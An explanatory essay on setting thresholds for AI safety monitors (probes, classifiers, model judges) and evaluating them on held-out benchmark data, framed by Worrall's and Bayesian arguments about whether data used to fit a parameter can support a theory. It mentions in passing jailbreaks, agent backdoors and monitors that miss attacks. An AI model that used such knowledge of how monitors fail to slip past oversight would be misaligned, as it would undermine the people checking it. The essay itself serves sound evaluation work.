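# Held-out evaluation of a safety monitor calibrated on part of the same benchmark

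## How a safety monitor is calibrated and tested on one benchmark

A safety monitor scores the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An alarm may block a reply, send the exchange to a slower and more careful checker, or bring in a human reviewer. Companies that serve large language models run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests works only some of the time. Google, for instance, has put monitors for cyber-attack requests into its Gemini products, drawing on work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

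Before anyone relies on a monitor, its developer has to set the threshold and find out how often the monitor errs. Both require cases with known right answers, which are expensive. Developers therefore often take one benchmark (a fixed collection of labelled cases), set the threshold on part of it and report the error rates on the rest. Most people in machine learning regard this as routine, but it raises an old question in the philosophy of science about how strongly data can support a theory after some of the data have been used to adjust it.

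### From score to alarm

Karne (2026) writes in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that most deployed monitors are text classifiers, models acting as judge, or probes. A text classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label a request safe or unsafe. A model acting as judge gets a written policy and reasons about whether the text breaks it. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that model computes while processing a text. A probe adds little computation because the model computes those numbers anyway, whereas a judge comparable in size to the protected model can double the cost of serving it. Kramár and colleagues therefore also chain the two, so that a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model checks only the doubtful ones.

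The steps from text to alarm are easiest to follow in a linear probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses probes that take a language model's activations at one layer as it processes a prompt x, average them over the words of the prompt and rescale them to a common spread, giving z(x). The score is a weighted sum, s(x) = w·z(x) + b, and the monitor flags the prompt if s(x) reaches the threshold T. Other monitors flag low scores instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) starts from a signal of safety and raises the alarm at the first step where it falls below the threshold, which is equivalent once the sign is flipped. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to set, but somebody still wrote its prompt and may have revised it.

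Suppose now that a monitor has scored 500 harmless and 1,000 harmful transcripts. The counts are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless transcripts | 9 | 491 | 500 |
| Harmful transcripts | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, here 9/500 or 1.8%. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm, here 840/1,000 or 84%. Each rate rises or stays the same when the threshold is lowered, and falls or stays the same when it is raised.

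Both rates depend on what counts as one case. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) considers a harmless task that gives a monitor ten chances to raise an alarm, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the 5% figure would mislead a reviewer who handles whole tasks.

### Why an operator needs a threshold

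Many papers lead with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the harmful case and S⁻ is the score of the harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. The formula does not use a threshold, and neither the AUROC nor the table of counts above can be calculated from the other.

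An operator has to act on each case as it arrives, so a ranking is not enough. Shire and Kim point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but may push many harmless prompts over T. The AUROC also averages over all false-alarm rates, most of which are too high for any operator to accept. If 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92% score below every harmful case, the AUROC is a high 0.92. But any threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% must fall among the scores of that top 8%, above every harmful case, so the monitor detects none of the harmful cases.

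Something similar happens with real detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested one that compares a prompt's activations with banks of benign and malicious examples. Its AUROC was 0.942 against one family of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) on Llama-2. It caught 11.4% of these jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Gao reports a starker case, in which a monitor of a tool-using agent had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Some of that gap probably arises because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts and the detection rate over cases of ten attempts each.

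The tolerable false-alarm rate is often far below 5%. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million harmless requests daily. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic's earlier system flagged 0.38% of production traffic and judged that this limited its use. Their new system flags 0.05%, or 500 requests in a million.

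### What the developer fits, and on which data

Several parts of a monitor are adjusted before the threshold. Shire and Kim fit the weights w and the constant b of each probe. To choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights, they try every second layer with eight penalty strengths and keep the combination with the best AUROC on prompts not used in the fit. Kramár and colleagues compare rules for combining scores across a long text: the mean over all words, the maximum, and the highest average within a sliding window. They train each probe from 100 random starting points and keep the version with the lowest validation loss. They also try eight alternative prompts for their language-model judge, find no significant gain, and keep the original.

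Some of these choices matter much more than others. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, picking the best starting point instead of a middling one typically lowered the test loss by 0.003, while going from the plain averaging probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. Whatever its effect, each choice lets information from the data into the monitor.

Developers divide their data by role. They use training data to fit the weights and usually to choose the layer. They use the calibration slice, a part of the benchmark that many papers call a validation set, to set the threshold or any other parameter of the monitor. They use the held-out part only for the test. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, each probe had 4,000 training prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts for the threshold, and 2,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful prompts for the test, with no text in more than one role.

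The simplest way to split a benchmark is to shuffle its cases, but *IDEA* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in agents that operate apps on a screen, keeps all steps from one app in the same part of the split. Kramár and colleagues go further and take their validation and test cases from different distributions, so that they do not tune the threshold on the kind of data they later test it on.

### Two rules for setting the threshold

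Rule A sets the threshold at a quantile of harmless scores. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, ranks the harmless cases in the calibration slice by score, and lowers the threshold from the top score until that share of them would trigger an alarm. Shire and Kim define the threshold T exactly as the smallest harmless calibration score t such that at most 1% of the harmless calibration scores are t or higher. T is therefore near the tenth-highest score with 1,000 harmless cases and near the fiftieth-highest with 5,000. Karne uses the same kind of rule with 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

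With few calibration cases, the rule can control the false-alarm rate only coarsely. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) targets a 1% false-alarm rate, but its calibration split has only 51 safe trajectories, so a single false alarm gives a rate of about 2%. The paper therefore reports the false-alarm rate that each threshold actually produced on the test set. Tied scores cause a milder version of the problem. In *IDEA*, a large share of harmless steps have the same lowest possible score, so the actual rate can fall below the target.

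Under Rule B, the developer picks the threshold with the best accuracy on both classes, so the calibration slice must contain harmful cases as well as harmless ones. In the simplest version, the developer tries every threshold and keeps the one with the fewest errors, counting misses and false alarms equally. Kramár and colleagues use a general version that weights the errors. They give a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false alarm rate on innocent security questions that resemble attacks. The unequal weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic.

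*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a rule similar to rule B on models that pick up harmful behaviour during further training. It scores thresholds by F0.5, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and gives more weight to the latter. A threshold of 5% scored best, but the paper uses 6%, which scored almost as well and missed less, so the final choice still involved some human judgement.

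The two rules use different data to set the threshold. Under rule A, harmful cases don't affect the threshold. The false-alarm rate on the calibration slice matches the target for almost any score, even random numbers, so it isn't evidence that the monitor works. Under rule B, both error rates on the slice look better than they should, because the developer chose the threshold to make them look good.

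### Exchangeability

Whether rule A's target carries over to new cases depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the calibration and new cases changes none of the probabilities. Roughly, someone who saw only the scores could do no better than chance at guessing which came from the calibration slice.

A monitor scores 500 harmless calibration cases and one new harmless case. If the 501 cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 501 ranks. It is above the fifth-highest calibration score in five of those ranks, so a threshold at that score gives a false alarm with probability 5/501, just under 1%, even if the monitor is bad at detecting harmful cases.

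The same calculation is also used outside AI. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), a particle-physics paper, sets the alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate α at the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of n clean scores. For 500 scores and a rate of 1%, that is the 496th smallest, which is again the fifth highest. The calibration and test data are weeks apart, so the paper treats exchangeability as an assumption and checks it by counting false alarms on clean test data.

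The 5/501 is an average over all the calibration slices the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky slice can give a threshold that is too low. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish this average guarantee from a stronger one, under which the true false-alarm rate stays within the target for all but a small fraction of possible slices. For 95% confidence in a 5% target, Gao's formula requires at least 59 harmless cases to set any threshold, and a 1% target raises that to 299. With 500 cases and a 1% target, the threshold would move up from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest. Gao adds that the stronger guarantee requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable.

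### One developer, forty templates

This example, also invented, shows how the counts in the table could have arisen. A developer writes 2,000 transcripts from 40 templates, which are fixed scenarios with slots for names, tools and details. Twenty templates are harmless and 20 are harmful, and each yields 50 transcripts. The developer randomly draws 25 transcripts from each harmless template to form a calibration slice of 500. Rule A with a 1% target sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score in that slice. The other 500 harmless transcripts and all 1,000 harmful ones form the held-out part. Suppose the monitor's weights, layer and prompt come from elsewhere, so the threshold is the only thing the developer has fitted on this benchmark.

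On the held-out part, the monitor raises alarms for 9 of the 500 harmless transcripts, where about 5 would be expected, and for 840 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Because the harmless transcripts were split at random, the two halves are exchangeable within each template, meaning that swapping a calibration transcript for a held-out one from the same template changes no probabilities. This isn't guaranteed for a template outside the existing 40 or for transcripts written by someone else, and Tehabsim and colleagues found thresholds that failed on new kinds of data.

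*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists conditions that suffice for reading a benchmark score as an estimate of a model's error on new cases: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The estimate applies to that distribution, and any broader claim needs further assumptions and evidence for them.

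The developer in the example might want to make two claims. The first is that, assuming the monitor works, this threshold suits a 1% target better than a higher or lower one would. Evidence for this claim would be conditional support. The second is that the monitor separates harmful from harmless cases at the stated rates, and evidence for that would be unconditional support. A monitor that assigned random scores would probably also raise about five false alarms among the 500 harmless transcripts, but it would flag about ten of the harmful ones rather than 840. Which claim do the held-out counts support, and how strongly?

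## The view that data used to fix a parameter cannot support the theory

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether data used to fix a parameter can also support the theory that contains it. Some hold that the data can show which value to prefer but cannot support the theory. If they are right, the part of the benchmark used for calibration can justify the monitor's threshold but gives no reason to think that the monitor works.

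The main defender of this view is John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Steele and Werndl criticise the view in *Model-Selection Theory* (2016) and trace its main claims to his *Scientific Discovery and Theory-Confirmation* (1985). Worrall mostly discusses theories that entail definite results, and he sets statistical questions aside. A monitor's error rates are statistical, so applying his view to them extends it beyond the cases he had in mind.

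### From timing to use

The older debate was about whether it matters that a theory came before the evidence. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory deserves special credit for predicting a surprising fact, because it could not do so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing the ignorant. Karl Popper later sided partly with Whewell and counted only risky predictions in a theory's favor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts.

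Mercury's orbit is a problem for any rule that data can support a theory only if they were discovered after it was proposed. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts a little faster than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure. Physicists still took the result as strong evidence for Einstein's theory. In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that it counted as evidence because Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to build the theory. Zahar formally defined a novel fact in terms of the problem a scientist had set out to solve, but later writers kept the idea in his example, and call evidence use-novel if nobody used it to build or tune the thing it tests.

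Alan Musgrave objected in 1974 that if two scientists reached the same theory, one using a given fact and the other not, the fact would support the second scientist's theory but not the first's. He preferred the rule that a fact supports a theory if the theory's best rival does not also entail the fact. In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) answers with the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift that both Newton's theory and Einstein's explain. Under Musgrave's rule, the drift supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped supporting it once Einstein had published his, although neither Newton's theory nor the drift had changed.

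According to Worrall, data used to fix a parameter can support the choice of value but not the general theory. He thinks that neither the rule about timing nor the rule about rivals addresses what is wrong with a bad theory, which is that somebody tailored it to the facts. The simplest remedy is a no-double-use rule, under which data used to build a theory cannot support it at all. Worrall thinks this is too simple, because scientists properly use data to build theories all the time.

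### Creationism fitted to the fossils

Worrall's clearest illustration is a version of creationism that almost no scientist would defend. The fossil record looks like strong evidence for Darwin's theory. A creationist who believes that God made the universe in 4004 BC can match that theory's success by borrowing an idea from the Victorian naturalist Philip Henry Gosse. She adds to her theory that God put patterns in the rocks that look like the remains of extinct animals, and buried some bone-like objects as well. Her theory now entails exactly the fossils that geologists find. If entailing the right facts were all that mattered, the fossils would no longer favour Darwin's theory over hers.

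Worrall treats the creationist's move as a case of parameter fixing. Her general theory is that God created the world more or less as it now is. This leaves open what he put into it, so the details of creation are free parameters. Each fossil fixes one of them, and the result is a specific version of the theory. For someone who already accepts the general theory, the fossils are close to conclusive evidence for this version over a version without fossils, but they give nobody a reason to become a creationist. Worrall therefore says that the fossils give her version only conditional support. Unconditional support would also be a reason to accept the general theory.

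A parameter in this loose sense does not have to be a number. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a huge piece of Jupiter had repeatedly swept past the Earth in biblical times, causing events such as the parting of the Red Sea. Several cultures that kept written records had recorded no such catastrophe. Velikovsky proposed that these cultures had suffered collective amnesia, and he used the missing records to determine which cultures had suffered it. The developer of a safety monitor could do the same by declaring attacks out of scope after seeing that the monitor had missed them.

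### The same logic in good science

Worrall thinks that the judgement about creationism has to apply to respectable theories too. In the nineteenth century, the general wave theory of light left open the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist could find it by shining the light through two narrow slits and measuring the pattern of bright and dark bands, or fringes, on a screen. The theory gives

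λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the slits, D is the distance to the screen, and X is the distance from the central fringe to the next one. If the slits are 0.1 mm apart, the screen is 1 m away and X is 5.9 mm, then λ is about 590 nanometres.

The physicist now has a specific version of the wave theory, and it fits the fringes perfectly because she chose the wavelength to make it fit. If the spacing had been 5 mm, she would have got 500 nanometres and an equally good fit. Anyone who accepts the wave theory now has a conclusive reason to adopt 590 nanometres, give or take the measurement error, but the measurement gives doubters no reason to accept the theory.

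So the fringes bear the same relation to the wave theory as the fossils do to creationism. The difference is that physicists had other evidence for the wave theory and could therefore accept the version with the fitted wavelength outright, while the creationist has no independent evidence. This seems to be the best argument for Worrall's distinction. It explains why fitting a wavelength is good science and fitting God's choices to the fossils isn't, even though the fitting works the same way in both cases.

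The other evidence often comes from a further prediction of the version whose parameters the scientist has already fixed. With λ at 590 nanometres, the wave theory also predicts that when the same light passes through a single slit 0.2 mm wide, the first dark band on a screen 1 m away will lie about 2.95 mm from the centre. The physicist has nothing left to adjust, so this prediction could fail. If it succeeds, Worrall says, the result supports the general wave theory as well as the version with the fitted wavelength.

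The discovery of Neptune followed this pattern. Adams and Leverrier assumed that Newton's theory was right and used the unexplained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet would have to be. The irregularities gave only conditional support to the version of the theory with an extra planet. Observations of Neptune then supported Newton's theory itself.

A fact can also support a general theory if it follows from the theory's basic idea with very little added. Mars sometimes appears to stop, move backwards and then go forwards again. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre could reproduce this only by adding a smaller circle to the planet's orbit and adjusting its size and speed. If the Earth and Mars both go round the Sun, the backward motion appears whenever the Earth overtakes Mars. Worrall counts this motion as unconditional support for Copernicus's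 theory, although astronomers had known about it for centuries before Copernicus.

Worrall defines two kinds of support that evidence e can give to T′, a specific version of a general theory T. The evidence supports T′ conditionally to the extent that e and T together entail T′. It supports T′ unconditionally, and also supports T, if T′ entails e and scientists developed T′ from T independently of e.

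To justify giving weight to unconditional support, Worrall appeals to the common intuition that it would be a miracle if a theory passed such independent tests and were still completely wrong. He concludes only that the theory is probably along the right lines. He admits that this is not much of a justification, but he doesn't think any account of how evidence supports theories can offer a better one.

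### Two models, three points and a fourth

Steele and Werndl reject the rule as a general principle, but they also construct a small case in which it holds exactly. Two models relate a quantity z to two others, x and y, without any random error:

M′: z = ax + by + c

N′: z = dx + ey² + f

Each model has three free parameters. Steele and Werndl assume that the two models are equally probable at the start, and that all the specific versions of each model are equally probable too. They then supply three data points, and later a fourth.

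| x | y | Observed z | M′ fitted to the first three | N′ fitted to the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 78/7, or about 11.14 |

For M′, x is the same at the second and third points, while y rises by 1 and z by 4, so b = 4. From the first point to the second, x and y both rise by 1 and z by 2, so a + b = 2 and a = −2. The first point then gives c = 0. The same steps for N′ give 7e = 4 and d + 5e = 2, so e = 4/7, d = −6/7 and f = 32/7.

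Both models fit the first three points perfectly, and neither is better supported. If the third value had been 13 instead of 12, both would have fitted that too, with different parameter values. For the fourth point, M′ correctly predicts 10, while N′ predicts about 11.14. Since the models allow no error, the fourth point refutes N′.

On this view, a model with p free parameters generally uses up p of the n data points, and only the remaining n − p can support it or count against it. This is the simplest form of the parameter-fixing discount, the reduction in a theory's support because some of the data went into fixing its parameters. Steele and Werndl note that defenders of the view often stress the number of parameters, and they give Worrall's *Error, tests and theory confirmation* (2010) as an example. They also show that the count depends heavily on the set-up. If the data contain random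 error, no finite number of points fixes a parameter exactly, so it becomes less clear which data are used for fitting and which are left for testing.

### Particular points or an amount

The first three points differ from the fourth only in the order in which they arrived, so there is no reason to say that only the fourth supports M′. A modeller who fits M′ to the first, third and fourth points gets the same equation, and it correctly predicts 8 for the second. If she fits it to the last three, it correctly predicts 6 for the first. N′ predicts the wrong value for whichever point she holds back, though the size of the error varies.

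One choice of three points, the first, second and fourth, cannot fix all three parameters of M′ because the points lie on a straight line in x and y. Under M′, equal steps along a line must change z by equal amounts, so values of 6 and 8 at the first two points require 10 at the fourth, whatever a, b and c are. M′ has therefore already passed one test before the modeller uses the third point to finish the fitting. In every case, fixing M′ takes three points' worth of data and leaves one point's worth to support it.

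Worrall discusses a similar case with the two experiments on sodium light. One physicist uses the two-slit result to fix the wavelength and then predicts the one-slit result. Another does the reverse and arrives at the same theory. The two-slit result supports the theory only conditionally for the first physicist, but unconditionally for the second. Worrall admits that the two descriptions differ but thinks the difference is harmless, because each physicist has shown that the wave theory has "one unit" of unconditional support. A theory that entailed both results without any fitting would score two. The rival theory that light consists of particles, adjusted to match both results, would score zero.

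When Worrall compares theories in this example, he counts how much support each has, regardless of which experiment supplied it. The example has one parameter and two results, and he does not generalize it to a formula for p parameters and n noisy observations.

The two readings differ greatly in how much evidence they leave for a monitor. In the earlier example, the developer used 500 harmless transcripts to set one threshold. If the discount applies to the particular data used, none of the 500 can support the monitor. If the discount is an amount, fixing one parameter should remove much less than 500 transcripts' worth of evidence, and statisticians have ways to estimate how much.

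### The threshold and the forty templates

In Worrall's terms, the general theory in that example is that the monitor's score separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The specific version adds a threshold at the fifth-highest score in the calibration slice. The general theory does not entail a particular threshold, just as the wave theory does not entail the wavelength of sodium light, so the developer has to get the threshold from data.

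Rule A fixes the false-alarm rate on the calibration slice at 1%, so that figure gives the monitor no unconditional support. A developer who reported it as a finding would be like the creationist who points out that her theory entails the fossils.

The slice does support the threshold conditionally. If the score separates the two classes and new harmless transcripts resemble the old ones, the fifth-highest score is a sensible place to set the threshold for a 1% target. Worrall makes a comparable point about estimating the share of white balls in an urn from a sample. The sample supports the estimate, assuming balls are drawn at random from an urn whose contents do not change, but it gives no reason to be more confident in that assumption.

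The 500 harmless transcripts in the held-out part played no role in setting the threshold, so they are use-novel. They raised nine alarms instead of the expected five, which is unremarkable because roughly one random split in eight would give nine or more. But passing this test is little evidence for the monitor, because random scores would pass just as often. The test checks whether a threshold set on one half of the harmless transcripts suits the other half. Data can therefore be use-novel and still give the general claim almost no support. Worrall's argument from miracles leads to the same conclusion, because the result would not be a miracle if the monitor were useless.

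The two halves could also have swapped roles, like the two experiments on sodium light. Suppose that no scores tie and the developer sets the threshold on the other 500 harmless transcripts instead. Nine of them score at or above the old threshold, so the new threshold, their fifth-highest score, would be higher. At most four transcripts in the original slice would then raise an alarm. Unlike the two physicists, developers who used different halves would get slightly different thresholds, because their data contain chance variation.

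The 1,000 harmful transcripts matter most because Rule A doesn't use them. The monitor caught 840 of them, while random scores would have caught about ten. The claim that the score separates the two classes therefore passed a test it could easily have failed. On Worrall's account, this result unconditionally supports the general claim, at least for transcripts from these templates.

This support is unconditional only if the score was also built without the harmful transcripts, as the example assumed. Suppose the developer had tried the probe at ten layers and kept the one that best separated these harmful transcripts from the harmless ones. The harmful transcripts would then have helped to fix a parameter, even though they were not used to set the threshold. The same is true when a developer rewrites a judge's prompt after reading the attacks that it missed.

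Rule B does use the harmful transcripts in the calibration slice, and a strict reading of Worrall's rule allows them to support only the choice of threshold. That seems harsh, because no threshold could make random scores catch 84% of harmful transcripts at a false-alarm rate near 1%. A good result on the slice was not guaranteed, unlike the perfect fit to the first three points in the case of M′ and N′. Both Bayesians and philosophers who emphasise severe tests use cases like this to argue against Worrall's rule.

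### Whether the builder's history matters

Musgrave's worry about two scientists with the same theory has a more general form. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin wrote in 1997 that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem to bear on how good the theory is. A given monitor produces the same scores however careful its developer was, so it is unclear why the support for it should depend on how she built it.

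Worrall replies that his account depends on whether the general theory gives a reason for a particular value of the parameter, not on anybody's state of mind. The wave theory gave no reason to expect a wavelength of 590 nanometres for sodium light, whatever the physicists who used it were thinking.

Worrall then considers a physicist who guesses the wavelength exactly right, while a colleague measures it. He argues that the two-slit fringes don't unconditionally support the lucky physicist's theory, even though she never used them. She hasn't shown that anything in the wave theory leads to that value, so the success of her guess gives the wave theory no support. If the version with that wavelength then predicts a new result, the result supports the theory equally for both physicists.

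Another physicist might fit a parameter to data without noticing that the theory already determines its value. In that case, Worrall says, the data supported the theory unconditionally anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on a 1989 paper of his, explains that what matters is whether a theorist *needed* the data to construct the theory, rather than merely used them. On this reading, the history of a theory is only a clue to the logical relation between the theory and the evidence. Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, finds faults in Worrall's position but credits it with trying to keep such accidents of history out of the assessment of evidence.

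Worrall's wording does not always fit this reading. Steele and Werndl quote a later passage in which he says that what matters is whether the evidence "was used in the construction of the theory", and they read him literally. His definition of unconditional support also seems to be about history, since it requires scientists to have developed T′ independently of the evidence. The version about need is easier to defend, because it gives the same theory the same support regardless of who built it.

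Patrick Maher made the opposite objection, that history matters more than Worrall allows. In his example, someone writes down the results of 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust her prediction of the last toss, but not that of someone who watched the 99 tosses, copied down the results and added a guess. Both have the same list and the same evidence, so timing seems to matter. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall denies that it does and argues that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own. An advance prediction guarantees that its author did not copy the results, which would explain why timing seems so important in this case.

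Worrall's answer about the lucky physicist also gives the right result for a monitor whose threshold was a lucky guess. Suppose one developer sets a threshold of 0.7 with rule A, and another picks 0.7 because it is a round number. The second developer then runs the monitor on the same calibration slice and finds five false alarms among 500 transcripts. This is a real test of her claim that 0.7 gives about 1% false alarms, since the claim could have failed. But the result does not support the claim that the score separates harmful from harmless transcripts, because any score without too many ties has some threshold that gives 1%.

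An outsider therefore doesn't need the developer's records to judge the threshold, because the definition of rule A shows that it requires no harmful transcripts. The weights of a probe are harder to judge, because an outsider can't tell from them which transcripts the developer used to fit them. Even if support depends only on the relation between a monitor and the data, the outsider will usually have to ask the developer how she built the monitor.

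## The view that the same data can both fit and support

Pollsters estimate a party's share of the vote from a sample of voters and cite the same sample as evidence for the estimate. Few people object, although under the simplest rule against using data twice, the sample would not count as evidence for that estimate.

Howson (1990), a Bayesian philosopher, argues in *Fitting your theory to the facts* that data used to form a hypothesis can also support it. The example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an urn containing black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ticket k times, replacing it after each draw, and gets r black ones. She then proposes that the proportion of black tickets is r/k, within a margin that depends on k. Howson says that the draws support her hypothesis very well, even though she derived it directly from them.

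Bayesians hold that evidence supports a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. Suppose she gets 300 black tickets in 1,000 draws and then proposes that between 27% and 33% of the tickets are black. If all proportions were equally probable before the draws, the probability that she is right rises from 6% to about 96%.

The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts cannot support a hypothesis built to fit them, because they had no chance of refuting it. Howson replies that Giere confuses an experiment with its outcome. "Between 27% and 33%" is a definite claim, and the experiment could have produced an outcome that counted against it, such as 450 black tickets. As Hudson (2006) describes his position, Howson rejects only the claim that fitted data can never support a hypothesis, and does not conclude that they always do.

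Worrall could accept nearly all of this, because in his own urn example the draws do not support the sampling model, which assumes that every draw is independent and has the same chance of being black. The Bayesian calculation gives the same result. If all proportions are equally probable beforehand, every count from 0 to 1,000 has the same probability, 1/1,001, so a count of 300 supports the sampling model no more than 450 would have.

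The order of the draws, however, can be used to test whether they were independent. If all 300 black tickets had come first, nobody would believe that they were. The philosopher Deborah Mayo points out that statisticians routinely test their assumptions in this way. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014), she contrasts taking the average of a sample with counting its runs of similar outcomes, which uses the same observations to answer a different question. Rule A allows a similar check because it fixes how many of the 500 calibration transcripts raise an alarm, but not which ones. If all five alarms came from one template, the developer would have reason to doubt that her transcripts behave like independent draws.

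### Averaging over a model's parameter values

The urn example has only one general model, so it leaves open whether calibrating data can support one general model over another. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that they can. Bayesians call the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence E the likelihood of that hypothesis. For a general model L, they average the likelihoods of its specific versions L₁, L₂ and so on, and weight each version by how probable it would be if L were true:

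Pr(E | L) = Σ Pr(E | Lᵢ) × Pr(Lᵢ | L)

The evidence then changes the odds between L and a rival Q by the ratio of their likelihoods:

Pr(L | E) / Pr(Q | E) = [Pr(E | L) / Pr(E | Q)] × [Pr(L) / Pr(Q)]

If the likelihood ratio is above 1, E supports L over Q. Neither formula has a term for whether anyone used E to choose among the versions.

Steele and Werndl compare a straight line with a curve:

L: y = at + b + error

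Q: y = at² + b + error

In both models, a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 4, so each model has 16 versions. Steele and Werndl give the models the same number of parameters to keep penalties for complexity out of the argument. In an invented data set, y is 3 when t is 1, and 5 when t is 2. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and all versions of a model are equally probable beforehand. The likelihood of a version is then proportional to e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of its squared misses. A perfect fit counts as 1, and a version that misses only one point, by 1, counts as 0.61.

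| | Versions that hit both points | Versions that miss only one point, by 1 | Average over all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (line) | 1 | 2 | 0.178 |
| Q (curve) | 0 | 2 | 0.081 |

The data favour the line by about 2.2 to 1. They also calibrate it by raising the probability that a = 2 and b = 1, given that L is true, from 6% to 35%. Counting parameters alone would have suggested no support for either model, since fixing two parameters should use up both data points.

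The line does better because the parameters have to be whole numbers. If a and b could take any value, each model would have a version that passed through both points. Something similar happened with M′ and N′, the two models without random error. They had the same number of versions, all equally probable, and exactly one version of each fitted the first three points. The averages were therefore the same, and the points favoured neither model. So averaging gives Worrall's answer where his rule holds exactly, and also explains why the rule fails elsewhere.

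A general model can also gain support because the versions of it that fit the data are plausible. Steele and Werndl discuss two climate models that Reto Knutti and colleagues used in 2002 and 2003. Both leave open how much aerosols, small particles in the air, cool the planet through their effects on clouds. Fitting the temperature records gave the same range for this effect in both models, so the records supported neither model over the other. If one model had fitted the records only with a cooling effect much stronger than the physical estimates, the records would have supported the other model more.

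Steele and Werndl (2016) take a case from Willett and colleagues (2007), who studied the rise in humidity at the Earth's surface between 1973 and 2003. Willett's team compared a climate model with both human and natural influences to one with only natural influences. They knew the pattern of change each influence would produce, but had to estimate its strength from the humidity data. Their best estimates were 1.12 for the human influence and 2.22 for the natural one, and neither 95% confidence interval included zero. They concluded that no version of the natural-only model fitted well enough.

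The natural-only model is the fuller model with the human influence set to zero, so when Willett's team estimated the strength of that influence, they also tested whether the model needed it. The estimate could have been close to zero, in which case the same procedure would have given them no reason to prefer the fuller model.

Bayesians do forbid counting one piece of evidence as two. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring and some hair found at a murder scene. He can't then cite the earring and the hair again to become more certain. In the example of the line and the curve, this mistake would square the likelihood ratio, turning 2.2 to 1 into 4.8 to 1. A developer makes the same mistake if she trusts her monitor because of its calibration results and then presents those results as an independent reason to trust it.

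### Severe tests

In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) also rejects the no-double-use rule, but without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a claim if the claim passes a severe test, meaning that the data fit the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. When somebody has used the data to arrive at the claim, Mayo asks how often the whole procedure that led from the data to the claim produces false claims.

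Mayo was herself converted to this view after someone backed into her 1976 Camaro. In her 2014 paper, she recalls that the search for the culprit began by looking for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. One nearby car fitted perfectly and had paint chips on its fin. The match both suggested the hypothesis that its driver was responsible and provided the evidence for it. It was still good evidence, because the fin of an innocent driver's car would probably not have matched.

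Confidence intervals work the same way. A statistician takes n independent measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ and calculates their mean M. Her 95% interval for the true mean runs from about M − 2σ/√n to M + 2σ/√n. The interval is bound to fit the data because she centred it on their mean. But M falls within two standard errors of the true mean about 95% of the time, whatever the true mean is, so her procedure produces a false interval only about 5% of the time. Mayo says that the interval has passed a test with a severity of about 0.95. By this she means that the method is reliable, not that this particular interval is 95% likely to be right.

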